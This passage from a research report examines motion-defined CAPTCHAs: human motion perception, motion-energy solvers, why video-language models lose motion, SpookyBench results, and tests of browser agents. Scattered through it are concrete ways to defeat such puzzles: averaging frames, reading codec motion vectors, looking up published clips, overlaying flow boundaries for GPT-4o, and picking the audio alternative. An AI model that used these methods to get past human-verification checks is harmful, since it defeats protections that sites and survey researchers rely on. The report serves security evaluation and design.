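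Repeating noise can reveal the letters if the animation runs long enough. SpookyBench's sheets wrap around, so a row that leaves at one edge returns at the other. If the sheets move one row per frame and the clip lasts a full cycle, every letter pixel in a given column shows the same values in a different order. Those pixels therefore have the same average, and the background pixels in that column share another. With 540 rows at 50% density, the two averages typically differ by several grey levels, so averaging the frames reveals the shape. A generator can prevent this by adding new random rows instead of reusing old ones.

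Video compression can make an animated CAPTCHA easier to solve. Common formats save space by copying blocks from earlier frames and storing how far each block moved. These stored movements are a rough form of optical flow, and a program can read them directly from the file. A block on the outline of a letter contains two motions, so no single copy fits it well. At low quality, the encoder may blur that block and leave a visible trace in a still frame.

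A program can solve some of these puzzles without perceiving the hidden content. The word in zikero's demonstration was in the page's code, where a script could read it. Bleeker and Gotsch published more than a hundred ready-made clips along with their generator. If a site uses those clips, an attacker can identify a clip from one frame and look up its answer, even though one frame of a newly generated puzzle would be useless.

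## How people see shapes defined only by motion, and who cannot

Most people can see a motion-defined shape without training. Vision scientists can describe much of this ability as a calculation, so programs can detect these shapes too. People get worse at seeing them as the display becomes briefer, sparser or noisier, and some people can't see them at all.

### Four kinds of motion display

Common fate is the tendency to see things that move together as one object. Wertheimer (1923), in *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms*, showed people a row of dots in natural groups and then suddenly shifted some of them upward. When a whole group moved, viewers often noticed only that something had changed. When he moved dots from two neighbouring groups, viewers were confused and sometimes saw the moved dots as a new group. Movement can therefore override grouping by distance, and it is the only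 grouping cue in a motion-defined CAPTCHA.

Random-dot displays measure how much common motion a viewer needs. In the standard task, the viewer decides whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) gave this task to neural networks in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*. Animals answer faster and more accurately at higher coherence, when more of the dots follow the common motion. In monkeys, neurons in brain area MT respond to the motion at each moment, and neurons in area LIP appear to add up that evidence until the animal decides.

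Wispinski and colleagues calculated that a solver using a single time step could answer at most 80.3% of their trials correctly. Their networks, which had memory, did better. If every trial were equally hard and the steps were independent, combining four steps would raise accuracy from 80.3% to about 96%.

In structure from motion, differences in speed reveal a solid object. Imagine a drum covered in dots, with radius R, turning about a vertical axis at ω radians per second and seen from far away. A dot on the front at a horizontal distance x from the axis has

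depth z = √(R² − x²) and sideways speed ωz.

Dots in the middle move fastest and dots near the edges hardly move, so each dot's speed gives its depth, up to a common scale. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (Kumar and Giese, 2026) describes an experiment by Singer and Sheinberg (2008) in which people recognised objects and animated figures in dot fields when the frames played in sequence, though each single frame resembled random noise.

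Biological motion is the movement of a living body. Gunnar Johansson filmed actors with small lights attached to their joints, so that only about a dozen moving dots were visible. According to *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light*, adults watching the films vividly saw a person walking, dancing or cycling, but recognised nothing in single frames. Recognition took about 200 milliseconds, or six frames at 30 frames per second.

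A single frame of such a film can still contain information, because the dots mark out a posture. In *Perception of biological motion from size-invariant body representations*, 27% of viewers recognised a human figure when shown one characteristic posture that changed size from frame to frame. A CAPTCHA designer therefore has to hide the body's dots among other dots.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, built CAPTCHAs from three of these effects and tested them on 30 people. Each puzzle was a looping three-second video with six possible answers. Accuracy was 100% for text defined by common motion, 100% for rotating objects and 98.8% for human actions. So people with suitable eyesight can solve all three kinds almost perfectly at moderate difficulty.

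### Motion energy, step by step

Suppose a pattern moves right at speed v. If I(x, t) is the brightness at position x and time t, then

I(x, t) = I₀(x − vt),

where I₀ is the brightness at time zero. Stacked in order, the frames form a block in which each moving dot traces a slanted line. The slant gives the dot's direction and speed, and motion-energy models measure it directly.

Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common fate*, used a version that Simoncelli and Heeger published in 1998 to explain the behaviour of neurons in MT. It works as follows:

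1. Each filter multiplies the brightness values in a small region, over several frames, by fixed weights and adds up the results. The weights form slanted stripes, so the total is large, positive or negative, when the pattern moves in the filter's preferred direction at its preferred speed.
2. The model squares each total. A black dot on white then counts as much as a white dot on black.
3. It averages the squares over neighbouring positions. Chance matches between unrelated dots are scattered, while a moving object produces similar responses across its whole surface.
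4. It divides each filter's result by the combined result of all the filters at that place. Otherwise, a high-contrast patch could look like strong motion.
5. It combines filters with different orientations, because one filter measures only movement across its own stripes. If one filter measures 3 pixels per frame to the right and another measures 4 pixels per frame upward, only a diagonal movement of 5 pixels per frame fits both. The model then squares, averages and divides again.
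6. A separate neural network reads the resulting motion maps at five scales and marks each pixel as object or background.

The model combines evidence over time in the first step, since its calculation covers nine frames, and over space in the third and fifth.

### Forty optical-flow models and twelve people

Tangemann and colleagues compared this model with 40 neural networks that estimate optical flow. They kept each motion estimator fixed and trained the same kind of segmentation network on its output, using 901 computer-generated videos of everyday objects. They then tested the systems on random-dot versions of similar videos, which kept the movements but removed useful appearance cues. Each version had 500 dots, and each dot lasted eight frames.

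They scored each result by dividing the area where the predicted and true objects overlapped by the total area that either one covered. A perfect score is 1.

| Motion estimator | Ordinary videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion energy, original weights | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow, the best flow network on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| RAFT, its best version on dots | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| FlowFormer++, its best version on ordinary videos | 0.908 | 0.092 |
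| Motion energy, weights learned from scratch | 0.593 | 0.027 |

The flow networks match features between two frames, using features learned from textured scenes. Giving them nine frames did not close the gap, nor did a more elaborate segmentation network. The design of the motion-energy model is not enough by itself, since the same design did very badly on dots after learning its weights from ordinary videos (last row). Removing the averaging over neighbouring positions also lowered the score on dots, to 0.421, but slightly raised the score on ordinary videos.

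None of these systems was trained on random dots, so their low scores show only that flow networks trained on ordinary scenes can fail on a new kind of input. Networks may still be able to learn to handle it. An attacker could train one on examples of the CAPTCHA, or just shift and compare the frames if the textures slide steadily.

Tangemann and colleagues compared the systems with 12 people. Each participant did 500 trials, watching a one-second video of a shape moving among random dots and then choosing between two still shapes. People did better than every system based on a flow network, while the motion-energy system matched the best participants. Some people pressed the wrong key by accident, so their scores slightly understate how well they saw the shapes.

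A program can solve these displays without reproducing everything people see, because it only has to give the right answer. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten motion models on the Rotating Snakes illusion, a still picture that seems to turn. Only one model, which combines motion-energy filters with a later integration stage, partly reproduced what people see, and it often gave the opposite direction for the red-green version. Motion energy is therefore an incomplete account of human vision.

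### Human judgements and GenMatter

The program in *GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) models a scene as small particles of matter grouped into larger clusters that can each shift and rotate as a unit. It infers the particles and clusters most likely to have produced the observed movements. This puts common fate into a probability model, in which points probably belong together if one movement explains them all.

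Li and colleagues made 27 random-dot videos in which some dots followed the objects and others flickered at random. They showed the videos to 150 people, who judged whether a red dot and a green dot belonged to the same object. GenMatter's accuracy on each video closely tracked people's (r² = 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). For FlowSAM, a segmentation system that uses optical flow, r² was 0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the clusters from GenMatter, its r² fell to 0.35 or 0.41, depending on how they set up the particles.

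The program also made the same mistakes as people. In one video with slow sliding motion, 84% of people wrongly judged that the two dots belonged to the same object, as did the program in 88% of its runs. When an object rotated quickly, 90% of people and 86% of runs gave the right answer.

Li and colleagues also tested structure from motion, using 140 short videos of objects rotating in front of backgrounds with the same texture. GenMatter labelled 94% of pixels correctly, compared with 87% for FlowSAM. A program can therefore find the objects, but Li and colleagues give no human scores for these videos, so we can't tell how it compares with people.

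Kumar and Giese put common fate into an even simpler formula. For each 9-by-9 patch of pixels, their program turns every estimated movement into an arrow of length 1 and takes the length of the average arrow:

c = ‖(n₁ + n₂ + … + n₈₁) / 81‖.

If all the arrows point the same way, c is 1. If the 81 directions are random and independent, c is typically about 0.1. The program ignores patches where c is below 0.30, which removes much of the flicker.

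These programs use different methods, and none needs special hardware. GenMatter, for example, runs on one graphics card. A motion-defined CAPTCHA therefore relies on a weakness in particular solvers, not on an ability that only people have. An attacker can add a motion calculation to a solver that lacks one.

### Where people start to fail

Kumar and Giese measured how much less accurately people recognize actions when they can see only motion. They showed 22 people ordinary clips of five exercises, such as lunges and pull-ups, and then tested them on new clips without feedback. People correctly named the exercise in 98.9% of the ordinary test clips, 84.0% when dense noise showed the same movements, and 78.7% when 500 short-lived dots did. In the dense version, any part of the background that had not moved in the original clip stayed still, which made the body easier to separate from it.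 The clips came from real footage, some of it filmed with a moving camera, and the researchers excluded clips that were too easy or too hard. The scores in Zhang and colleagues' test suggest that a CAPTCHA designer can choose clearer movements.

How long people need to watch a moving figure depends on what they have to judge. They can recognise a walking figure within 200 milliseconds (6 frames at 30 frames per second), but according to *Gender Perception From Gait*, they need at least 1.6 seconds (48 frames) to judge the walker's gender clearly better than chance. People in Upadhyay and colleagues' test also did much worse at lower frame rates.

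Larger dots are easier to see, but fewer of them fit inside the shape. A letter stroke of 12 by 60 pixels holds 720 single-pixel dots but only 45 blocks of four by four pixels, so the blocks show its outline in less detail. Very small dots are close to the limit of eyesight. At 50 pixels per degree of vision, which Rosario and colleagues treat as a standard laboratory set-up, one pixel spans 1.2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), and normal eyesight resolves about one arcminute. On a phone with finer pixels, the speckle could blur into grey for some visitors.

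People can recognize a moving figure despite some changes in its shape. In the experiment with figures that changed size, 60 of 100 viewers reported seeing a person when the figure also walked, without being told to look for one. The size changed at random in every frame, which disrupted the paths of the dots but kept the postures in order. A letter that turns into a different letter has no such stable order, so the result does not show that people could read it.

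Lowering the coherence to stop solvers that analyse motion also makes the puzzle harder for people. Suppose a viewer's evidence for the right answer in a left-or-right puzzle averages d, with random error of standard deviation 1. The viewer answers correctly when this evidence is above zero, which has probability Φ(d), the share of a standard bell curve below d. As with patches of pixels, d is proportional to coherence and to the square root of the number of comparisons.

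If people make effective use of only 1% of the comparisons a program makes, their d is a tenth of the program's. When people have d = 2, they are right 98% of the time, while the program has d = 20 and almost never fails. Cutting the coherence to a fifth lowers people to d = 0.4 and 66% accuracy, but the program still has d = 4 and fails about three times in 100,000. The 1% is only an illustration, and the general-purpose model that Tangemann and colleagues tested was no better than their best participants. But lower coherence does not stop a solver that never compares frames, so in this example the designer loses human visitors without stopping either kind of solver.

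### People whom the puzzle excludes or endangers

Studies that measure human pass rates usually leave out people who are likely to struggle. Tangemann and colleagues excluded one of their 13 volunteers because of poor eyesight, and Li and colleagues accepted only people with normal colour vision and normal or corrected eyesight. Small samples can also miss rare conditions by chance. If a condition affects one person in 100, a random group of 30 people has a 74% chance of including nobody who has it.

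Blind visitors can't use a motion-defined puzzle at all, and a text description of the answer would also give it to bots. The World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2* (2023) require a site that uses a CAPTCHA to describe the CAPTCHA's purpose in text and offer an alternative that uses another sense, usually hearing. W3C's note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* warns that audio puzzles can also be hard to use and that people who are both deaf and blind may be unable to use either version. It also discusses checks that require no action from the visitor, such as looking for signs of automated behaviour.

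The alternative also limits the site's security. If a bot passes the motion puzzle 1% of the time and the audio puzzle 60% of the time, its owner will request audio, so the site is no safer than its audio puzzle.

People with low vision may have trouble separating the dots. Enlarging the page makes the dots bigger, but it can push part of the shape off the screen. Brain damage can also impair motion perception while leaving recognition of still objects largely intact. Someone with this condition may be unable to read a letter defined by motion, even though they can read ordinary text. *Distinct Biological Motion Perception in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a meta-analysis, points to differences in how autistic people see biological motion. The tasks in this field range from detecting a walker to judging emotion, so a difference in one does not mean that autistic people will fail an action-recognition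 CAPTCHA, and designers would have to test whether they do.

Flashing images can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. W3C's guidelines allow at most three flashes in any second unless the flashes are small or faint enough, and they count a flash as a pair of opposite changes in brightness. If a speckle becomes black or white at random 30 times a second, it changes colour 15 times a second on average, which counts as 7.5 flashes. The guidelines exempt fine, balanced patterns such as white noise with squares less than 0.1 degrees wide. Neighbouring squares in such a pattern flash out of step, so the area's overall brightness hardly changes.

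On W3C's example screen of 1024 by 768 pixels, 0.1 degrees is about 3.4 pixels. The exception therefore covers single-pixel speckle, but not the four-pixel-wide squares a visitor sees after enlarging the page four times, so designers need to check the animation at the sizes people with low vision use. The exception also does not cover flicker that brightens or darkens the whole picture at once, as in the video perturbations of Pony and colleagues, however small the pixels are.

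## How video-language models take in video and lose motion

Most people can see a shape defined by motion, and a short program can find one, but a video-language model usually has no separate step for calculating motion. It receives a limited number of still frames, converts them into lists of numbers and passes those to a language model, and information about motion can be lost at each stage.

### From a clip to an answer

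Software first samples the clip, keeping only some of the frames, because each extra frame takes more computation. The number kept varies widely. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 24 frames per second in one test, a rate the caller can set. It gave GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, 75 frames in total and the open models 64. *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark of temporal understanding, ran checks on GPT-5 at one frame per second. Researchers chose these settings, and a company's own app may sample differently.

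An encoder then cuts each frame into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Some encoders process every frame separately, while others combine adjacent frames. The open model Qwen2.5-VL combines them in pairs. Its first step takes blocks of 14 by 14 pixels across two frames and computes weighted sums of the pixels in each block. Sethuraman and colleagues found that the trained weights for the two frames were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.996 out of 1, so this step mostly averages the frames. If the weights were opposite, the sum would instead measure the change between the frames.

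After that, each token in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder exchanges information only with tokens in the same window of eight by eight patches. In the case Sethuraman and colleagues inspected, each window held 64 of 2,048 tokens, or 3.1%, and no window connected one pair of frames with the next.

A projector then converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can use, often compressing it. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reducing 4,096 tokens (16 frames of 16 by 16 patches) to 256. One kept all 16 time steps but only a four-by-four grid for each, and the other kept an eight-by-eight grid but only four time steps. The first preserves timing better, but each token summarises a square 56 pixels wide, which may be too coarse for a row of letters.

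The language model receives the remaining tokens in order, together with the question. It can compare tokens from different frames, but it can't recover detail that the encoder has dropped. If a token records only that a patch contains fine speckle, the language model can't determine which pixels were white.

Older video systems often had a separate motion input. According to *It's a Matter of Time* (2026), early action recognisers used optical flow, which took a lot of computation, while more recent models learn about time directly from the frames. These newer models therefore learn to detect motion only if their training rewards it, but single frames are enough to answer many questions about ordinary videos.

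### Noise drifting at 120 pixels a second

Suppose the speckle inside a letter drifts upward at 120 pixels per second and the background drifts downward at the same speed. At 30 frames per second, each texture moves four pixels between frames. Ten of the 14 rows of speckle in a patch are still there in the next frame, and a filter that covers both frames could detect the shift. At one frame per second, each texture moves 120 pixels between frames, so the patch contains entirely new speckle.

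The table applies the sampling settings above to a clip of 7.1 seconds, the average length in SpookyBench. It assumes 14-pixel patches and no resizing.

| Setting | Frames per second | Drift between frames | Speckle still in the same patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate set to 24 | 24 | 5 pixels | 64% |
| GPT-5-nano, 75 frames | 10.5 | 11 pixels | 19% |
| Open models, 64 frames | 9 | 13 pixels | 5% |
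| Models of Han and colleagues, 16 frames | 2.3 | 53 pixels | 0% |
| GPT-5 in *TimeBlind* | 1 | 120 pixels | 0% |

At one frame per second, a letter 100 pixels tall contains new speckle in every frame, because the old speckle moves out within 0.83 seconds. A program can still line up the backgrounds, but it has to match speckle that has moved 120 pixels between frames. Qwen2.5-VL's windows are only 112 pixels wide and don't connect those frames.

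A browser agent gets even less information about motion, because it usually receives separate screenshots instead of video. If five seconds pass between two screenshots, the noise moves 600 pixels, which is more than the 540-pixel height of a SpookyBench clip. If the generator keeps adding fresh rows, the second screenshot contains no speckle from the first, so comparing them reveals nothing. If the texture wraps around, moving 600 pixels is the same as moving 60, and a program could find that shift by trying all 540 possibilities.

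An agent that answers after one screenshot has only one frame, which shows nothing about the shape if the animation has no leaks. An agent that can run code can avoid these problems by opening the video file or capturing frames in quick succession.

### SpookyBench: 98% for people and 0% for models

The 451 clips in SpookyBench, the test set by Upadhyay and colleagues, show words (210), objects (184) or dynamic scenes (57). In the word and object clips, the speckle moves in opposite directions inside and outside the shape. The dynamic scenes come from real videos converted into depth maps, where brightness represents distance. Speckle moves where the brightness falls within a chosen range and stays still elsewhere.

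Six people watched every clip and typed what they saw. They identified 98.9% of the words, 98.2% of the objects and 94.3% of the dynamic scenes, or 98.0% overall. The group was small, but no one scored below 91% in any category.

All 29 models in the results table scored 0%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and open models with up to 78 billion parameters. One prompt told the models that the content was visible only through changes over time, and another took them through the task step by step. Upadhyay and colleagues accepted several labels for objects and scenes, and the score was still zero when they had GPT-4o judge the answers, allowing synonyms and partial matches. A solver that fails all 451 clips probably has a true pass rate below about 0.7%.

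The wrong answers had little to do with the clips. Models from the Qwen family repeatedly answered "clock" or "coffee cup". Others gave timestamps, repeated the prompt, or described cats and buildings that were not there. One answered that there were only random pixels, which is a fair description of a single frame.

The researchers also showed 120 of the clips at lower frame rates to three people, and tested four models at the same rates.

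| Frames per second | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At 10 frames per second, people recognised 80.0% of the objects but only 35.8% of the words. At one frame per second they did no better than the models, so a model's failure at that rate is not evidence that it detects motion less well than people do. The models' zero scores at 20 and 30 frames per second are stronger evidence. However, a model's software may resample a 30-frame-per-second clip before encoding it, so the test doesn't completely rule out sparse sampling as a cause.

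In the experiment most relevant to CAPTCHAs, Upadhyay and colleagues calculated optical flow with a method published in 2003. They drew the boundaries between areas that moved differently onto the noisy frames, then gave the marked frames to two of the models.

| Clips with motion boundaries drawn on | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Objects | 70.5% | 83.3% |
| Dynamic scenes | 1.8% | 3.5% |
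| Overall | 51.5% | 59.1% |

The overall figures fit a set of 423 clips with 156 objects, so this test probably left out 28 of the objects. Dynamic scenes stayed hard because limbs and other parts move in different directions, which breaks up the outline.

Both models scored zero without the boundaries. With them, GPT-4o would pass at least once in three independent attempts 93% of the time. An attacker has to realise that motion matters and add the calculation, but does not need to retrain the model.

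### Testing the claim of an architectural inability

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models have a "fundamental architectural inability" to process information conveyed only by motion. The project's web page, *SpookyBench* (2026), extends this claim to every modern video-language model. The experiment with drawn boundaries supports part of the argument. It shows that the clips contain enough information and that the models can read many of the shapes once the motion is visible in a still frame, but it doesn't show whether different training would let them find the motion themselves.

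The researchers fine-tuned two models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 400 clips for up to 30 passes through the data, and both still scored 0% on the test clips. Training on 100 or 1,100 clips gave the same result. Even the largest set is small for learning a new visual skill; Wu and colleagues trained their CAPTCHA solvers on about 9,000 examples per puzzle type. The test also counted only exact answers, so a model that had begun to detect motion but could not yet read a word would still score zero.

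In an easier test, the researchers trained two vision networks to detect only whether a clip contained a hidden shape. One was V-JEPA 2, whose encoder processes several frames together. Both stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even an encoder designed for video couldn't detect that a shape was present, which suggests the problem is deeper than a shortage of training examples.

But the networks also failed on the clips they were trained on, reaching only about 52% to 53% accuracy after 80 passes through 100 clips. Large networks can normally memorise 100 labelled examples even when the labels are meaningless, and each clip here had its own noise to memorise. This failure suggests that the training settings were unsuitable or that the networks did not receive enough detail. The researchers had shrunk the clips to 256 by 256 pixels, about an eighth of the pixels in a full SpookyBench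 frame, which could blur much of the finest speckle into grey.

A third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0% on the same yes-or-no question. Random answers would have scored about 50%, so the model probably failed to answer in a usable form, and its score is weak evidence of whether it could see the shapes.

The design of Qwen2.5-VL also only partly fits the architectural explanation. Its encoder cannot compare one pair of frames with the next, and that limit is architectural. But its first layer covers both frames in a pair, and it averages them because of the weights it learned. Different weights in the same layer could measure change or movement over a few pixels. With enough suitable training, the model might therefore learn to detect some of the motion without a change in architecture, although nobody seems to have shown this for SpookyBench.

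One passage in the paper appears to contradict the 0% results. It reports that word detection was close to zero below a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 decibels and jumped to 85.7% above it. It also reports that step-by-step prompts helped with general identification, whereas in the main results they made no difference.

The passage doesn't specify which clips produced the 85.7%, or which of the paper's four signal-to-noise measures it uses. On the basic measure, which compares motion boundaries with the noise in a frame, the benchmark's words average −39 decibels. The threshold is about 15,000 times higher, so the successes would have to come from much clearer clips outside the benchmark. On the measure of motion coherence, the words average 7.8 decibels and vary little, so nearly all of them would be above the threshold and the models should have read most of them. The two results are compatible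 only if the passage describes other, easier clips, or if it is left over from an earlier version of the experiment. In either case, the passage isn't evidence that the models could read the words in SpookyBench.

All four closed models were also more than a year old by October 2026. No independent group appears to have rerun SpookyBench on newer models, and tests of newer models on motion-defined CAPTCHAs use different clips. The 0% result is strong evidence about the models in the table, but much weaker evidence about models in general.

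### Motion in ordinary video

Models also miss motion when every frame shows something recognisable. Sethuraman and colleagues gave eight models videos in which the camera panned left or right, tilted up or down, or zoomed in or out, and asked which of the six movements each video showed. Guessing would score 16.7%. The models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest, while people scored 98% on a sample of 50 clips.

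The researchers interpret scores below 16.7%, the score expected from guessing, as a sign that some models systematically favour wrong answers, but the samples are too small to be sure. Even if all 500 videos in the camera tests had been used for this task, guessing would produce a score of 13.7% or lower about 4% of the time. Since several models scored below chance, one score that low could easily be luck. Gemini's 24.3% is clearly better than guessing, but too low to be much use in practice.

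To find where the motion was lost, Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to distinguish four kinds of camera motion. Chance accuracy was 25%. The classifiers reached 39.3% on the encoder's output and between 32% and 37% at later stages. Since simple classifiers could extract very little motion information even from the encoder's output, changing the later layers of the language model would be unlikely to recover it.

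Another of their tests spread a video's content across several frames by replacing each frame with four masked copies, each showing only about 19% of the picture in narrow strips. On questions about the order of events, people still got 97% of the questions right that they had answered correctly with the normal videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, although it received 24 frames per second.

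Part of this drop could come from the unfamiliar look of the masked videos. To check this, the researchers cut still pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini answered 40% of questions correctly when it saw the quarters in sequence and 76% when it saw them in a grid. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores were 4% and 48%. So the models often failed to combine pieces over time that they could combine within one picture. If a CAPTCHA reveals its answer piece by piece, an attacker could paste the frames side by side to make it easier for a model to solve. This would help much less with a motion-defined shape, because the model would still have to match individual speckles between the noisy frames.

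Han and colleagues tested whether models can tell if a video is playing forward or backward, using videos of events that can't naturally happen in reverse. People judged the direction correctly 89.2% of the time, compared with 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.6% for GPT-4o. Guessing would give 50%.

They then tested encoders without a language model by training a small classifier, called a probe, on each encoder's output. V-JEPA's larger version reached 88.8%, close to the human score, while the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL reached only 50.7%. The Qwen2.5-VL result seems to conflict with that of Sethuraman and colleagues, whose probe reached 73.1% on the same encoder using different videos.

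The design of the probes may explain much of the difference. Han and colleagues' probe takes a weighted average of all the tokens, ignoring their order. If an encoder handles frames separately and doesn't mark their positions in time, a reversed video produces the same tokens in a different order, and the probe can do no better than chance. The probe that scored 73.1% received the frames' features in sequence, so it could compare earlier and later ones. The 50.7% therefore doesn't show that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder loses all information about direction. More convincingly, the whole model still scored 49.3% after training on the task, even though its language model receives the tokens in order.

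In the tests by Sethuraman and colleagues, direction also became harder to detect deeper in the language model, with the probe's accuracy falling from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SPOD* that models hold evidence about time that they don't fully use. Their measure of how much a frame stands out was on average about 2.8 times higher for frames marked as scene changes than for others. But such frames often look different from their neighbours, so this isn't evidence that the models also track small shifts in random speckle.

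The projector can also lose motion information. Han and colleagues connected the encoder InternVideo2 to a language model and trained the combined model to judge direction. With a common type of projector that condenses the video into a fixed set of summary tokens, accuracy stayed near 50%. A simpler projector that kept all 16 time steps reached 92.0% with 256 tokens and 95.1% with 1,024. When the simpler projector merged time steps to keep more spatial detail, accuracy with 256 tokens fell to 78.8%.

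The best model combined this encoder and the time-preserving projector with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 98.1%, above the human score of 89.2%. The same combination scored 50.7% when trained without questions about direction. So both the components and the training data mattered, and a model with the usual sequence of encoder, projector and language model can learn to use motion.

Training can also make other video models more sensitive to frame order. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model tested on a benchmark of paired questions where chance was 13.3%. The model scored 58.1% when it received 32 frames in order, 13.2% when the frames were shuffled, and 7.4% when it received a single frame.

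These results weaken the general claim that video-language models can't learn from motion, but the videos showed recognisable objects. A model can track the pieces of a glass to judge whether it is breaking or reassembling. To read a motion-defined word, it has to compare fine speckle across frames before it knows where the letters are. The model that scored 98.1% also saw only 16 small frames per clip.

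Another option is to give a model motion as its input. *The TIME Machine* (2026) trains a video model on the paths of tracked points instead of on images, and reports that the model learns efficiently and can fill in missing paths. But the model depends on a separate program to track the points. If that program was trained on ordinary scenes, it could do badly on moving speckle, as Tangemann and colleagues' flow networks did on random dots.

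## Tests of motion-defined CAPTCHAs on models and browser agents

In SpookyBench, models only had to say what a clip showed. A CAPTCHA also appears on a web page, where the visitor has to enter an answer and may try again. Three studies published between December 2025 and September 2026 tested complete motion-defined puzzles on people and machines. Nearly all the people passed and the machines mostly failed. But the studies used such different attackers and sample sizes that some of the failures are much stronger evidence than others.

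### DOT-BI: one hidden number

Bleeker and Gotsch designed DOT-BI to keep bots out of online surveys. Participants watch a clip of speckle and type a number that is visible only through the speckle's motion. Bleeker and Gotsch suggest adding a misleading question, such as one that asks people to watch the video and then enter their favourite number. People follow the instruction hidden in the video. A bot that can't read that instruction will probably answer the question as written, which identifies it as a bot.

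Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, 181 typed the number in the clip correctly, so the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. They took 10.7 seconds on average from opening the page to submitting. In a supervised laboratory study, all 27 students who saw the clip also passed, but they spent 21.3 seconds on the page. Another 12 students took the same survey without the clip and rated it slightly harder to use than the students who saw the clip did.

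The machine test was much smaller. Bleeker and Gotsch gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking the same clip, which hid the number 243, ten times each. Gemini confidently gave a wrong number every time. GPT-5 worked for several minutes, tried several programs and stopped without an answer. Explaining in the prompt how the clip worked didn't help either model. GPT-5's failure is less of a problem for an attacker, because a solver that detects that it has failed can send the puzzle to a paid worker instead of submitting a wrong answer.

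Ten failures don't rule out a useful pass rate, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. All ten runs also used the same clip, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on other numbers, speeds or scales.

GPT-5 ran code as an agent in this test, so its failure is more interesting than Gemini's. But none of the programs listed by Bleeker and Gotsch aligned the moving textures first. The designers say a specialised algorithm might find the number if it corrected for the shifts and changes of scale.

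The survey also doesn't show that DOT-BI catches bots in practice, since only one respondent failed. Bleeker and Gotsch cite an estimate that AI generated about 31% of the answers in a range of surveys. DOT-BI would not detect a person who reads the number and then lets a chatbot fill in the rest of the questionnaire.

### Next-Gen CAPTCHAs: the motion puzzles and the rest

Liu and colleagues report scores of 5.9% for the best browser agent and 98.8% for people across 27 puzzle types, most of which do not involve motion. In seven types, shapes are visible only through the movement of noise or dots, and the visitor does tasks such as counting circles, reading a word, assembling a jigsaw or matching solid objects. In three more, visible objects move, and the visitor has to follow a path, notice that an object has changed behind a screen, or put together animated jigsaw pieces. The remaining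 17 types test skills such as counting holes, folding boxes and judging shadows.

The table separates the three groups. The counts come from converting the published percentages for each type into numbers of puzzles.

| Model behind the agent | Motion-defined shapes (7 types) | Visible moving objects (3 types) | Other puzzles (17 types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 85 |
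| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 140 | 0 of 60 | 12 of 319 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 of 140 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 319 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 1 of 140 | 0 of 60 | 5 of 319 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1 of 140 | 0 of 60 | 4 of 319 |

The four models that attempted every puzzle solved 1.4% of the motion-defined ones and 1.8% of those in the 17 other types, so hiding the shape in motion made little difference. They solved none of the puzzles with visible moving objects, which have no concealing noise. All the agents saw the page as screenshots, which makes any moving puzzle harder. The few motion-defined puzzles that were solved involved counting, clicking or selecting, where a lucky guess is possible. No agent read a hidden word or completed a hidden jigsaw.

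GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted only 135 puzzles, five of each type, because they were slow and expensive to run. GPT-5.2 sometimes took up to an hour on a single step. Its 5.9% pass rate represents eight solved puzzles, and a score of zero on any type means it failed five. A solver with a true pass rate of 30% would fail five puzzles in a row 17% of the time. GPT-5.2's failure on all 35 motion-defined puzzles is more informative and suggests a true pass rate below about 8% on them. Even so, if its eight successes had been equally likely to fall on any of the 135 puzzles, there would have been about an 8% chance that none fell on the motion-defined ones.

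Scores for individual puzzle types also change from run to run. Gemini 3 Flash solved one of 20 circle-counting puzzles in the main test and four of 20 in another run. Claude Opus 4.5 solved four of the 135 puzzles in the main test and two with the same framework when Liu and colleagues compared agent frameworks. In that comparison, it solved six with Claude Cowork and none with CrewAI.

Liu and colleagues also chose the puzzles partly for their difficulty. They kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a pilot set of 20 and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it makes low scores likely, especially for Gemini 3 Flash and similar models. The average score measures how hard the selected types are, rather than how likely a new design is to resist agents.

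### Hints, human failures and file sizes

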